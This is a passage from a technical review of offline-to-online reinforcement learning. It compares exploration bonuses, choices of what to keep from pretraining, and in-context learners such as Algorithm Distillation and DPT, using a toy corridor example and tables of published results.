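The agent learns from the task reward alone, without the rate added to it, so the pretrained values still estimate return on the task. Sampling from the current policy keeps the search near behaviour that already earns some reward. McInroe and colleagues used a search width of 5 and a depth of 10 on three tasks, and a width of 50 and a depth of 3 on three others.

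The width w has a large effect in the corridor. If the policy steps right 5 per cent of the time, the planner has at least one rightward step to choose from in 23 per cent of cases when w is 5, and in 92 per cent when w is 50. The planner takes such a step because it leads into unrecorded cells.

But the density describes only the offline data, so cell 4 looks as unlikely on the hundredth visit as on the first, and in the middle of a long corridor a step left looks as unlikely as a step right. Once the agent is farther from the recorded cells than the planner looks ahead, the rate no longer favors moving outwards. A count bonus would still favor it, because the bonus is smaller for cells the agent has just visited than for the next one.

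McInroe and colleagues compared PTGOOD with eight other methods on seven walking and running tasks for simulated robots. The table shows the return after 50,000 online steps, averaged over five runs. R marks data from random behaviour, and MR marks the stored experience of a partly trained agent.

| Method | Half-cheetah R | Walker R | Hopper R | Ant R | Walker MR | Ant MR | Humanoid MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
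| PTGOOD | 8,867 | 959 | 3,246 | 5,624 | 953 | 5,866 | 15,050 |
| UCB, transition models | 8,170 | 811 | 2,251 | 5,022 | 772 | 4,509 | 12,079 |
| UCB, value networks | 7,300 | 740 | 2,037 | 5,290 | 783 | 5,328 | 13,183 |
| RND with two agents | 6,782 | 677 | 1,818 | 5,258 | 700 | 4,836 | 1,954 |
| Pretrained, no added exploration | 7,434 | 736 | 1,576 | 4,663 | 732 | 4,973 | 11,706 |
| No pretraining | 7,249 | 668 | 1,231 | 3,703 | 778 | 4,777 | 10,723 |
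| PROTO | 7,877 | 583 | 511 | 1,174 | 874 | 1,696 | 696 |
| PEX | 4,953 | 83 | 1,889 | 1,436 | 541 | 2,960 | 8,320 |
| Cal-QL | −315 | 45 | 57 | −309 | 106 | 990 | 381 |

PTGOOD had the highest average on all seven tasks, and its lead was statistically significant on five. The pretrained agent without any exploration method also did well, beating RND or one of the UCB agents on several tasks. Cal-QL did badly, partly because it had only 50,000 steps. With two million steps, it learned good policies on the Walker and Ant tasks with MR data, but it still learned nothing useful from random data.

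The method in the RND row, like OOO, separates exploration from the task. One agent explores with the bonus, and a second learns from its data with the task reward alone. This didn't prevent the collapse on the humanoid, where the second agent scored about a sixth of what the plain pretrained one did. Neither agent uses pessimism at any stage, which may be one cause, given Mark and colleagues' experience with TD3, but McInroe and colleagues didn't test this.

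McInroe and colleagues also looked at why the other agents stopped improving on the walker. The disagreement that guided the UCB agents was high at first and collapsed at about the time their returns levelled off. The policies of the UCB agents and of the pretrained agent without added exploration also became less varied, while PTGOOD's policy stayed varied throughout.

These results come from tasks in which a slightly better movement immediately earns slightly more reward, so a method that searches near the current policy suits them well. When McInroe and colleagues added too much noise to the planner's actions, the search strayed too far and performance dropped sharply. The corridor is different because no policy there is slightly better than "always left".

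### States that leave many options open

The methods so far treat one unfamiliar state much like another. Garg and colleagues direct the agent towards states from which it can reach many different places. They measure this by empowerment, which is how strongly the agent's choices influence what follows:

E(s) = max over π of I(s⁺; z | s)

Here z is one of K numbered skills, s⁺ is a state that the agent reaches later, with nearer ones more likely, and π is the policy that carries out the skills. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the skill reveals about the later state. With two skills, empowerment is close to log 2, or 0.69, if they lead to entirely different places, and zero if they lead to the same place. Garg and colleagues use 50 skills, so empowerment can be at most about 3.9.

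This estimator learns from recorded transitions without rewards, whereas earlier ones needed the agent to try its skills in the environment. It uses the backward recursion to predict which states each skill would visit, and trains the skills to reach states that are easy to tell apart. A cloning term keeps the skills close to recorded behaviour. In a maze, the estimates were highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. For an ant with a football, they were highest next to the ball.

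Garg and colleagues don't add empowerment to the reward directly, because the agent might then stay at a junction forever. They train a network B(s, a) to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere in the trajectory that contains the step. The policy maximises

f(s, a, g) + β × B(s, a)

plus a term that keeps its actions varied. Here f estimates how likely the action is to lead to the goal g, and β is the bonus weight. Since the highest value counts whether it comes before or after the present step, the agent loses nothing by leaving a junction after visiting it.

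They tested the bonus on nine combinations of task and dataset, with five runs of each, and compared learning curves. The bonus improved on the base agent in five: both cube-moving datasets, two of the three ant maze datasets, and one of the two datasets for a maze with teleporters. It made little difference in the other four, which included both football datasets. Adding the bonus to RND helped on the cube and in both mazes, and adding it to SUPE sped up learning on the cube and in the ant maze. They chose the best of several bonus weights for each task, which slightly favours the bonus.

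The agent also receives its goal as an input in every episode, so these are told goals. The estimator also misses options that are absent from the data. If the corridor data contain only leftward walks, every skill it can learn goes left, so its empowerment estimate at cell 0 is close to zero, although an agent there can reach both ends. Similarly, on the football task, with a strong cloning term and a dataset in which the ant nearly always dribbles when it is near the ball, the estimates were low exactly where the ball was.

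### Working along the edge, or switching policies

Other recent methods focus on the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states. NovelD rewards the agent for the increase in novelty from one state to the next. In the corridor, the step from cell 0 to cell 1 earns a bonus at first, and once cell 1 is familiar, the step to cell 2 does. ENTINEX, the method in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026), targets the same boundary but measures novelty by state entropy, roughly how thinly the agent's past visits are spread around a state. It outperformed the methods it was compared with on all the delayed-reward tasks tested. Its agents can also pretrain on the bonus alone before switching to the task reward, but they learn from acting in the environment, not from a fixed dataset.

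*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded for reaching the boundary may stay at the one point where the reward is highest. It proposes a reward that makes the agent travel along the boundary instead. The agent learns this behaviour entirely offline, and the data it then gathers can be used for another round of offline training. The agent is meant to stay near the states in its data, to keep robots and cars out of situations they can't recover from. If each round added one cell to the corridor data, the agent would need ten rounds to reach +10.

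HiP3, from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains a pool of policies, from ones that pursue the highest predicted return to ones that avoid uncertainty, so the amount of caution can be chosen in the online phase. Many other model-based methods train one policy on the predicted reward minus λ times the model's uncertainty, which fixes the amount of caution in advance. In a preliminary experiment, the most optimistic policy did best when the physics and rewards changed after pretraining, and the most cautious did best when they stayed the same.

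Online, a selection rule chooses a policy from the pool at each step, based on the current state. Across 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 89 on unchanged tasks and 77 on changed ones, on D4RL's scale, compared with 66 and 44 for Cal-QL. A model-based agent that started from scratch averaged 72 and 59, better than the pretrained competitors in the same table, so part of HiP3's lead probably comes from using a model. A version of HiP3 with a single policy averaged less on each of the 12 changed tasks.

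The experiments changed gravity, friction, noise and the weights of reward terms, but the robots still earned reward for moving forward. HiP3's selection rule learns from the reward at each step. In the corridor, it would receive only zeros until an episode ended, so it would have little information for distinguishing the policies. Optimism also has a narrower meaning here than in the theory. The optimistic policy uses the model's predictions without a penalty, but if the model predicts no reward to the right, the policy has no incentive to go there.

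### What each method assumes about the reward

| Method | Where it sends the agent | When that is the right place to look |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, RND | Any state that is new to the agent | The budget is large enough to visit most new places |
| OOO | The same places | As above, and the agent reaches the reward at least a few times |
| UCB | Actions on which its networks disagree | The networks happen to disagree on the way to the reward |
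| PTGOOD | Unrecorded actions close to the current policy | Small improvements lead to the reward |
| Empowerment bonus | Recorded states with many possible futures | The way to the reward passes through such a state |
| Boundary methods | Just outside the familiar region | The reward is near the data, or there is time for many rounds |
| HiP3 | Where one of its pretrained policies goes | Some policy in the pool already heads the right way, and rewards come often |
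| ExPLORe | Recorded places with unknown rewards | The data include the rewarded place |

ExPLORe, Li and colleagues' optimistic labelling method, makes the strongest assumption and searches most efficiently when that assumption holds. Novelty bonuses assume the least, but they lead the agent to waste visits. Mark and colleagues put decoys in their point maze to cause such visits. Ni and colleagues argue that preparing a more varied policy before the online phase is often more efficient than exploring harder during it. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that people who record expert demonstrations also record some exploration. Both proposals require someone to choose what variety to include before knowing which rewards it will need to help find.

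The offline data alone can't show which assumption is correct. Suppose 100 corridors of equal length start from cell 0, the recorded walks cover one of them, and the only reward is at the end of another. An agent that tries a new corridor each time needs about 50 trips on average. It could learn from high empowerment at cell 0 that the junction is important, but not which corridor to take. A correct hint that narrowed the choice to ten corridors would reduce the average to five or six trips, but with a wrong hint the agent would try ten empty corridors first.

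## What should be kept from the offline phase: the policy, the value estimates or the data?

After offline training, the corridor agent has a policy that walks left, a value network (usually called the critic) that values the first step left at 0.90, and 300 recorded steps. Most fine-tuning methods keep all three in the online phase. Mark and colleagues' OOO discards its exploration policy and relearns from the data, and other researchers have tried different combinations.

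| Method | Policy at the start | Critic at the start | Replays offline data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL and most others | Pretrained | Pretrained | Yes |
| WSRL | Pretrained | Pretrained | No |
| RLPD | Random | Random | Yes |
| CFP | Pretrained | Random, then a short warm-up | Yes |
| OPT | Pretrained | Pretrained, plus a new one | Yes |

### Keeping the networks and dropping the data

Replaying a large dataset adds computation to every online update, and pessimistic training on it tends to slow later improvement. But an agent that simply drops the data can lose its skills, as the corridor's fine-tuning methods showed. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* traces this loss to the first online updates.

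The critic's training target for each step includes its own estimate of the next action's value. A robot hardly ever repeats a recorded action exactly, so this estimate is often one that pessimistic training has pushed down. Suppose the next action is worth 0.80 but the critic estimates 0.30. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no immediate reward, the target for the present step is 0.29 instead of 0.76. The error then spreads to earlier steps, because their targets depend on this step's estimate. By the time the values recover, the low estimates have already made the policy worse. On a simulated kitchen task, IQL and CQL fell to almost no successes this way and never recovered.

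Warm-start RL (WSRL), the paper's remedy, has a simple procedure:

- load the pretrained policy and critic, and discard the dataset
- let the frozen policy act for 5,000 steps, and store the results
- train both networks on these steps and on new ones, with four updates per step and no pessimism.

The critic therefore trains first on data from its own policy. This worked better than either seeding the memory with 5,000 steps from the offline dataset or keeping the whole dataset. Without the warm-up, WSRL learned more slowly or varied much more between runs. It also learned much more slowly when Cal-QL replaced the ordinary online method, even with the warm-up.

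Starting from the pretrained policy was crucial on the kitchen tasks. Starting from the pretrained critic sped up learning in the ant mazes, where the data cover a wide range of states, but made little difference on the kitchen and robot-hand tasks.

WSRL also worked on a real robot arm that fits a block with pegs into a frame. Cal-QL, pretrained on about 17,000 recorded steps, succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. WSRL collected warm-up data for 11 minutes, learned for another 7 minutes, and then succeeded in all 20. A method that started from random networks and replayed the same data still failed every trial after 50 minutes. It often drifted to positions outside the data and stopped.

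All of these tests used the same task before and after pretraining. In the corridor, running the frozen policy for 5,000 steps would add about 1,667 walks to the left end.

### Keeping the data and starting again

RLPD makes nearly the opposite choice. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, skip pretraining altogether:

- start the policy and ten critics from random weights
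- keep the offline data in one memory and the agent's own steps in another
- draw half of every training batch from each
- make many updates per step, using the lowest estimate from one or two randomly chosen critics as the target.

RLPD's even split between offline and new data matters when the offline dataset is large. If a million offline steps share one memory with 10,000 new ones, a random batch of 256 contains two or three new steps on average, whereas RLPD's batch contains 128. Ball and colleagues found that a shared memory filled with mediocre walking data gave a good start but limited later improvement.

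RLPD also needs protection from extrapolation error, since its critics train on offline data without any pessimism. It uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed size. As a result, no estimate can exceed the size of the last layer's weights w:

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

The bound prevents an untried action from receiving an absurdly high value, but it doesn't push that value below those of the recorded actions. The bound can also rise during training, so the value estimates could still reflect a reward of 10 at the end of the corridor.

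Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 tasks, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in each group of tasks. It solved all six ant mazes in less than a third of the online steps earlier methods had used. In one experiment on the robot-hand tasks, they cut the data from 500 trajectories to 22 human demonstrations. RLPD still did better than earlier methods had with the full data, but it made no progress without layer normalisation.

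But those 22 demonstrations all showed the task being done, and the ant-maze data include successful runs. RLPD allows the policy to go elsewhere but doesn't encourage it to. A corridor agent trained this way would start by moving at random, like the untrained one, but unless it found the +10 early, the offline half of every batch would teach it that walking left earns reward.

### Three regimes

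WSRL beat RLPD in the WSRL paper's tests, and it does so again in an ant maze in Li and colleagues' *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. RLPD wins by a wide margin on a task where a robot hand moves a ball to a target. The study explains such reversals by comparing the pretrained policy's performance with that of the recorded behaviour, and fine-tuning should protect whichever is better.

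The study uses two terms from research on continual learning. Stability is how well the agent keeps what it already had, and plasticity is how much it can still improve. Let J be the average return, π₀ the pretrained policy and π_D the behaviour in the data. The prior is the larger of J(π₀) and J(π_D). Then

best result = prior + stability + plasticity

where stability is the lowest return during fine-tuning minus the prior, and plasticity is the highest return minus the lowest. Suppose the prior is 0.6, and the agent's return drops by 0.4 to 0.2 before it climbs by 0.7. Its best result is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 0.9.

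Of the 0.7 in plasticity, 0.4 only recovers what the agent had lost, so the net improvement is 0.3. An agent that fell to 0 and then climbed to 0.9 would have a plasticity of 0.9 and the same best result. The equation holds by definition and predicts nothing by itself, but the claim about which source to protect can be tested.

Li and colleagues tested it on 21 dataset-task pairs from D4RL, pretraining on each with Cal-QL, ReBRAC and behaviour cloning. Each of the resulting 63 settings had ten runs of 500,000 online steps. Two of the online methods stay close to the pretrained policy, either by collecting 5,000 warm-up steps as WSRL does or by keeping the pessimistic training. Two others fill half of each batch with offline data, and one of them also resets the networks. A reset replaces the pretrained weights with random ones, so RLPD is in effect pretraining followed by a full reset.

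In each setting, they compared the better policy-anchored method with the better data-anchored one, and counted a tie if their returns differed by less than 0.05, on a scale where an expert scores about 1.

| Which methods won | Policy better than data | About equal | Data better than policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored to the policy | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear winner | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchored to the data | 2 | 4 | 19 |

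The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings and backwards in 3. Always choosing the policy would have been right in 27 settings, and always choosing the data in 25. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the rule is right in 37 settings and backwards in 2.

What to keep from the offline phase can depend on the pretraining method, even when the data are the same. In one large ant maze, the recorded runs have an average return of about 0.11. Cal-QL trained on these runs produces a policy that scores 0.25, so the policy is worth protecting. Behaviour cloning on the same runs scores 0, so in that case the data are worth protecting instead.

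The average improvements over the prior after 500,000 steps show how costly each mistake is.

| Online method | Policy better than data | Data better than policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | +0.43 | −0.22 |
| Warm-up | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| Pessimism kept | +0.32 | −0.39 |
| Data replay | +0.42 | +0.02 |
| Data replay and reset | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Pessimism and data replay | +0.27 | −0.17 |

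When the policy is better than the data, replaying the data lowers performance by about 0.05 compared with the warm-up, whereas leaving the data out when they are better lowers it by 0.2 or more. The results vary a lot between tasks, but keeping the data seems safer if a designer is unsure which case applies. The critic's errors also support keeping the data. When the data were better and the agent didn't replay them, the critic's errors on the offline data rose above 1,000 in a typical case, about ten times as high as when the policy was better.

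Resets helped most when the policy was poor and online training was long. They beat plain replay in 13 of the 23 settings where the data were better. When the policy was good and online training lasted only 50,000 steps, a reset left the agent slightly below its starting performance, while the warm-up gained 0.17.

### Is a pretrained critic worth keeping?

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (July 2026) isolates the effect of pretraining the critic. Each comparison uses two agents that start with the same policy, trained by imitation on between 10 and 100 demonstrations. One agent starts with a critic trained on those demonstrations, and the other starts with a random critic. Online, the policy proposes eight actions and a second small network slightly adjusts a copy of each. The agent then takes the action the critic rates highest among the eight originals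 and eight adjusted versions.

On six robot-arm tasks, with three runs each, the pretrained critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Any early lead it gave disappeared. Raising the number of updates per step from 1 to 20 or switching to RLPD's training method made no important difference.

The paper's explanation is that the pretrained critic estimates the value of continuing to act like the old policy, while fine-tuning needs the value of acting like a better one. These values differ even when the old policy already succeeds nearly every time. Three attempts to shift the critic's estimates towards the better policy's value before collecting new experience also failed to help.

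A narrow policy makes this worse. If the policy always does nearly the same thing in a given state, the critic can learn how good the state is but not which action is better. The leftward corridor data are an extreme case because they contain only one action for each recorded cell.

The paper proposes training several policies on the same demonstrations and letting all of them act at the start of the online phase. Each policy imitates the demonstrations a little differently, so the critic learns from more varied behavior. On average, this performed 1.26 times as well as an agent with a pretrained critic. Using five extra policies worked best, even though the total number of trajectories stayed the same. But five copies of the corridor policy would all walk left, so the method depends on the imitations differing in a useful way.

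In August 2026 a separate group, also Li and colleagues, went further with critic-free pretraining (CFP). CFP trains the policy by imitation for a million updates with no critic. It then adds a new critic and trains both networks on the offline data for a short warm-up, usually 10,000 updates, which takes about 30 seconds. The agent then fine-tunes as usual, with the offline data still in its memory.

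They added CFP to four existing methods and ran them on eight groups of robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after a million online steps. QC and QCFQL plan five actions at a time.

| Task | Base method | Pretrained critic | Fresh critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes, task 4 | QCFQL | 0 → 31 | 0 → 98 |
| Three cubes, task 4 | QC | 0 → 38 | 0 → 68 |
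| Sixteen-button puzzle, task 4 | QC | 1 → 1 | 15 → 85 |
| Scene with several objects, task 1 | QCFQL | 100 → 100 | 16 → 100 |
| Four cubes, task 4 | QC | 0 → 90 | 0 → 72 |

The largest single gain in the table is QC's on the puzzle, but the three-cube tasks are the only group where all four methods ended higher on average with a fresh critic. On many easier tasks, both versions end at 100. On the three tasks with human demonstrations, CFP gave no consistent improvement, much like the July result. Its drawback, shown in the fourth row, is that imitation alone often gives a much worse starting policy.

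Li and colleagues argue that during a long offline phase, the critic learns the low returns of many failed trajectories and then undervalues good actions. On the three-cube task, the old critic's average estimate stayed low during fine-tuning, while the fresh critic's rose quickly. The fresh critic trains on the same offline data, but receives only a hundredth as many updates before new experience is added.

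Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, keep the old critic and add a second one. Their method, OPT, lets the frozen policy act for 25,000 steps, then trains the new critic on both those steps and the offline data. During fine-tuning the policy follows a mixture:

(1 − κ) × Q_old + κ × Q_new

In the ant mazes, κ rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the corridor agent has found +10, and the value of the first step right is still 0.2 under the old critic but 6.0 under the new one. At κ = 0.1 the mixture is 0.78, below the 0.90 for going left. The agent changes direction once κ passes about 0.12. Keeping the old critic therefore delays the agent's response to a discovery, though only slightly in this example.

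A new critic with random weights and no extra training did worse because it disrupted the policy early on. In the large ant maze with "play" data, raising κ gradually gave a score of 78, compared with 59 for a constant κ of 0.5. Shin and colleagues also gave RLPD an offline phase, which raised its average score over nine walking and running tasks from 96 to 99, or to 102 with OPT. On those tasks, pretraining therefore added little to an agent that already replayed the data.

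The variety of the critic's training data seems to explain part of the disagreement. A pretrained critic helped in the ant mazes, and Yang and colleagues suspected that the critic was what transferred when their agents practised goals on the other side of the table. Both critics had learned from varied movement, whereas the July test used only successful demonstrations. But CFP's three-cube data are varied too, and the pretrained critic held back all four methods there, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

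### When the better reward is somewhere else

None of these experiments removes the goal from the data, so any conclusion about a missing goal is an inference. In the regimes study, the dataset and the task always come from the same environment with the same rewards. Li and colleagues chose average return as their measure for simplicity, and they leave state-action coverage to future work as a possible "second-order" factor. When the best reward is missing from the data, coverage may well matter more than average return.

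With the leftward corridor data, the policy and the data both score 0.90, so the rule predicts that it doesn't matter which one the agent protects. This is correct, since protecting either one leads to −3.

The rule could mislead with a slightly richer dataset. Suppose half of the recorded walks go left and earn 0.90, while the other half go right, stop at +8 and earn nothing. The data average 0.45. An IQL agent with the settings used earlier (τ = 0.9 and β = 10) learns to go left almost every time and scores 0.90. That is twice the data's average, so under the rule its policy should be protected. WSRL would then discard the recordings, even though half of them lead to within two cells of the reward of 10.

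The IQL policy steps right from cell 0 about once in 8,000 episodes. A policy that copied the recordings would go right in half of its episodes, and would usually find +10 soon after reaching +8. The IQL agent has the stronger prior by the measure that defines the regimes, but it explores much worse.

Keeping the data would not be enough on its own. The recorded walks to +8 have a reward of zero, so an agent that replays them unchanged will learn that going right is worthless. It would also need something like ExPLORe's optimistic labels, or a bonus for the cells beyond +8. But the data can be relabelled later, as OOO does when it retrains a policy on everything the agent has collected. This isn't possible with only the policy, because training has already discarded some of the recorded actions.

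The critic is probably the first thing to discard when the reward is likely to change, unless it was designed to accept a new reward or goal, as with successor features. Whether to keep the policy is harder to decide because it depends on the task. An ant's policy includes the ability to walk, which took a lot of data to learn and is useful whatever the reward. In the corridor, walking takes no skill and the policy has learned only to go left. Resetting the policy would therefore cripple the ant but remove nothing the corridor agent needs.

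## Can a pretrained model find new goals without changing its weights?

Most of the agents described so far respond to a new reward by updating a network. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the pretrained weights fixed. The model is usually a transformer, a network that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Its input includes the agent's past states, actions and rewards in the new task. When the agent finds a reward, it becomes part of the input, and the same weights produce different actions from then on.

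To find new goals without changing its weights, a model needs offline data from many tasks that differ in where the reward is. A thousand walks in one corridor cannot teach it to use its history, because the best action in each cell never changes. At test time, the model enters a task that was not in the data, without being told the goal. It must find the reward, which belongs to the same family as the rewards in its training data.

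### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate the process of learning. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved everything each agent did, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. The transformer then learned to predict every action from the earlier part of the same record, by minimising

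−(sum over t) log P(action at t | history before t, observation at t)

In such a record, later episodes are better than earlier ones. A model that predicts the next action accurately must therefore produce slightly better behaviour than its input contains. The input has to span several episodes, since a single episode contains no improvement to copy.

A learner that starts by moving at random in the corridor finds the +10 after about four episodes and, some time later, walks straight to it. Records like this from many corridors, with the large reward in various cells, would all contain the same pattern, in which the learner wanders, finds the reward, and then returns to it.

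One test of Algorithm Distillation (AD) changed which goals were common. The task was a row of ten slot machines. The reward favoured the odd-numbered machines 95 per cent of the time in training and the even-numbered ones 95 per cent of the time in the test. AD coped with the change better than RL², a method that learns to adapt by acting in many tasks. However, the reward had occasionally favoured even-numbered machines in training, so the test doesn't show whether AD can find goals that are absent from its data.

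### Predicting the best action

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) does not imitate a learner. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, build each training example from three parts:

- a history of steps from one task, which may be quite random
- a query state from the same task
- the best action in that state, as a label.

The model learns to predict the label from the other two parts. After training, its weights stay fixed. In a new task, the model starts with an empty history, samples actions from its own predictions, and adds each finished episode to the history.

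The labels have to come from someone who knows where the goal of each training task is, which is a strong requirement. Lee and colleagues relaxed it by taking the labels and histories from agents trained on each task with PPO, a standard method for learning by acting, and the model did about as well.

### The Dark Room

Lee and colleagues' main test of new goals is a room of 10 × 10 cells, one of which is an invisible goal. The agent perceives only its own coordinates. It starts each 100-step episode at (0, 0), can move in four directions or stay put, and gets a reward of 1 for each step on the goal. The researchers picked 80 cells at random as training goals and held out the other 20. For each training goal they recorded 1,000 histories of 100 random steps.

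In the offline version of the test, the model receives one fixed history from a room with a held-out goal and then has to act. Given random histories with an average return of 1.1, DPT averaged 61.5. A perfect agent that knew the goal would average about 92, since a goal d moves away yields a return of 101 − d.

Missing information probably explains much of the gap. If the 100 recorded steps fell on the 100 cells at random, 37 per cent of the histories would never reach the goal, and a wandering agent misses it more often because it keeps revisiting the same cells. When the history included the goal, DPT went straight there. AD did well with expert histories but worse than DPT with random ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to AD's training, which teaches it to improve on its input but not necessarily to reach the best policy.

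Starting online with no history, DPT solved the held-out tasks faster on average than AD and finished with a higher return than RL². PPO, which learned each room from scratch, made no significant progress in 40 episodes, though it does learn each room when given 100,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes. The comparison with PPO slightly favors DPT, because DPT was pretrained on 80,000 histories and as many labels from other versions of the same room, while PPO had no pretraining data.

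The Dark Room is also an easier test than it sounds, because a sweep that runs along one row and back along the next visits every cell in 99 moves and so fits inside one episode. An agent that sweeps until it gets a reward and then stays there would average 51.5 in its first episode. From the second episode on, it could walk directly to the goal and average about 92. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines. The Dark Room tests learned search in a room whose size, starting point and type of goal are all familiar. It is surprising that DPT learned to search at all, because its labels are always the best move for an agent that already knows the goal.

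### Where the search comes from

Suppose all 100 cells were training goals, equally often. In the labels, the agent first moves up or down to the goal's row and then along it. From the corner, the right first move is "up" for 90 of the goals, "right" for nine and "stay" for one. With an empty history the model cannot tell these tasks apart, so the best prediction it can make is up with probability 0.90, right with 0.09 and stay with 0.01. If the history shows that every row but the bottom one is empty, the prediction becomes right with probability 0.90. In general,

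M(a | s, D) = sum over tasks τ of P(τ | D) × π*_τ(a | s)

where D is the history, P(τ | D) is the probability of task τ given that history, and π*_τ is the best policy for task τ. Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result for sequence models in general. If a hidden quantity varies between training sequences, a model that predicts well ends up with the remaining uncertainty about that quantity in its predictions.

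Sampling from these predictions is close to an old method called posterior sampling. The method keeps a probability for every possible task, draws one task at random according to those probabilities, acts for a whole episode as if it were the true task, and then updates the probabilities. The agent explores without an exploration bonus because it sometimes draws a task whose goal is somewhere it has not yet been.

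Drawing one task for the whole episode is important. Suppose all the pretraining corridors have a reward of 1 at the left end, and half also have a reward of 10 at the right end. A posterior sampler walks to the right end in half its episodes. A model that samples each step separately chooses a direction at random again in every cell, so it reaches the +10 in only 23 per cent of its episodes.

Lee and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for a modified DPT, which also conditions on the states and actions of the current episode. In the corridor, a first step to the right is the best action only if the reward is at the right end, so after taking that step the modified model keeps going right. They prove that this model behaves exactly like posterior sampling if it fits the pretraining distribution perfectly and the policy that generated the recorded histories used no hidden knowledge of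 the task. The DPT in their experiments approximates this model.

### Goals with no probability in pretraining

The equivalence gives DPT a bound on its regret, the total return it loses by not following the best policy. Averaged over the test tasks, the regret over K episodes is at most about

C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK)

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. C is the largest ratio between how often a task occurs in testing and how often it occurred in pretraining. It resembles the coverage coefficient, but it applies to whole tasks instead of states and actions.

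If one in a hundred pretraining corridors has the reward at the right end, and the test corridor is of that kind, C is 100. The agent learns nothing by walking left, because the result is the same in both kinds of corridor. Its chance of going right therefore stays at one in a hundred per episode, and it needs 100 episodes on average to find the reward. If no pretraining corridor had a reward at the right end, C is infinite, and an exact posterior sampler never goes there.

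The 20 held-out goal cells of the Dark Room also have zero probability in pretraining, so the bound doesn't apply to the experiment that made DPT known. Even if it did, it would be of little use, because with 40 episodes and C = 1 it allows a regret of about 1.4 million, while an agent that never finds the goal has a regret of at most 4,000.

Finding a held-out goal is still not very hard. The route to a training goal crosses every cell to its left in the same row, so an agent that visits only the 80 training goals will cross about seven in eight of the held-out ones on the way. The difficulty is that the agent has then received a reward in a cell where no training task had one, so every task in the formula above has probability zero and the formula is undefined. What the model does next depends on how its network interpolates.

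This setup is very favourable to interpolation. With 80 of the 100 cells as training goals, the chance that an inner held-out cell has no training goal among its four neighbours is about one in a thousand. The same rule, "go back to where the reward was and stay", also works for every goal. Lee and colleagues found that DPT did about as well on held-out goals as on training goals, as expected if the network had learned this rule.

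### Withholding a whole region

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to scattered goals in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. If the black squares of a chessboard are training goals and the white squares are test goals, every test goal lies between training goals. They instead train on goals near the centre of the map and test on goals near the edges, with a penalty for hitting obstacles.

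Their method, SCARED, collected more reward and incurred less cost as its history grew, even on these outer goals. But it learned by acting in the training tasks, so its success is weak evidence about learning from fixed data. They also pretrained a version of AD on optimal trajectories with added noise, but it failed to adapt to the outer goals because the behaviour in those data was too uniform.

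*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) includes a test that starts from offline data. A simulated running robot has to match a hidden target speed between 0.1 and 3.0, and a four-legged robot has to move in a hidden direction. In the ordinary test, the held-out targets are scattered among the training targets. In the harder test, the models train on targets from the lower part of the range and are tested on targets from the upper part. The table gives the average returns, and for the speed task, a return closer to zero is better.

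| Method | Speed, scattered | Speed, beyond the range | Direction, scattered | Direction, beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | −78 | −137 | 591 | 205 |
| AD | −67 | −113 | 215 | 159 |
| DICP | −67 | −117 | 745 | 580 |
| IC-IQL | −57 | −102 | 713 | 540 |
| S-ICQL | −35 | −83 | 813 | 665 |

DICP plans with a learned model of the environment, and IC-IQL adds Q-learning to AD. Liu and colleagues propose S-ICQL, which combines elements of both. It learns to compress recent steps into a short description of the task by predicting rewards and next states, and it learns values as IQL does.

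Every method got worse beyond the range. DPT lost about two thirds of its return on the direction task, while S-ICQL lost 18 per cent. When Liu and colleagues plotted S-ICQL's task descriptions, the target speeds lay along a line from slow to fast and the directions around a circle. This arrangement plausibly makes it easier to extend what the model learned to a faster target.

The drop is not a clean measure of extrapolation, because faster targets may be harder to match and directions wrap around, so the highest angles are next to the lowest. The robots also get informative rewards at every step. The running robot's penalty, for example, shrinks as it approaches the right speed, so it never has to search without a signal. The results show that a frozen model can partly adapt to a goal outside its training range when the reward guides it there. They don't show whether it would search for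 a goal that gives no signal until it is reached, in a region where pretraining never had a goal.

### Larger rooms and other tasks

Success in the 10 × 10 room did not carry over to larger ones. Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in rooms of three sizes in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, with 80 training goals, 20 held-out goals and 40 episodes per goal in each. AD and DPT improved only a little over those episodes, especially in the larger rooms.

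Several things change with the size of the room. The last column of the table is a calculation from the number of training goals.

| Room | Steps per episode | Moves for a full sweep | Cells that are training goals | Inner held-out cells with no training goal next to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 99 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 20 × 20 | 200 | 399 | 20% | 41% |
| 40 × 20 | 800 | 799 | 10% | 66% |

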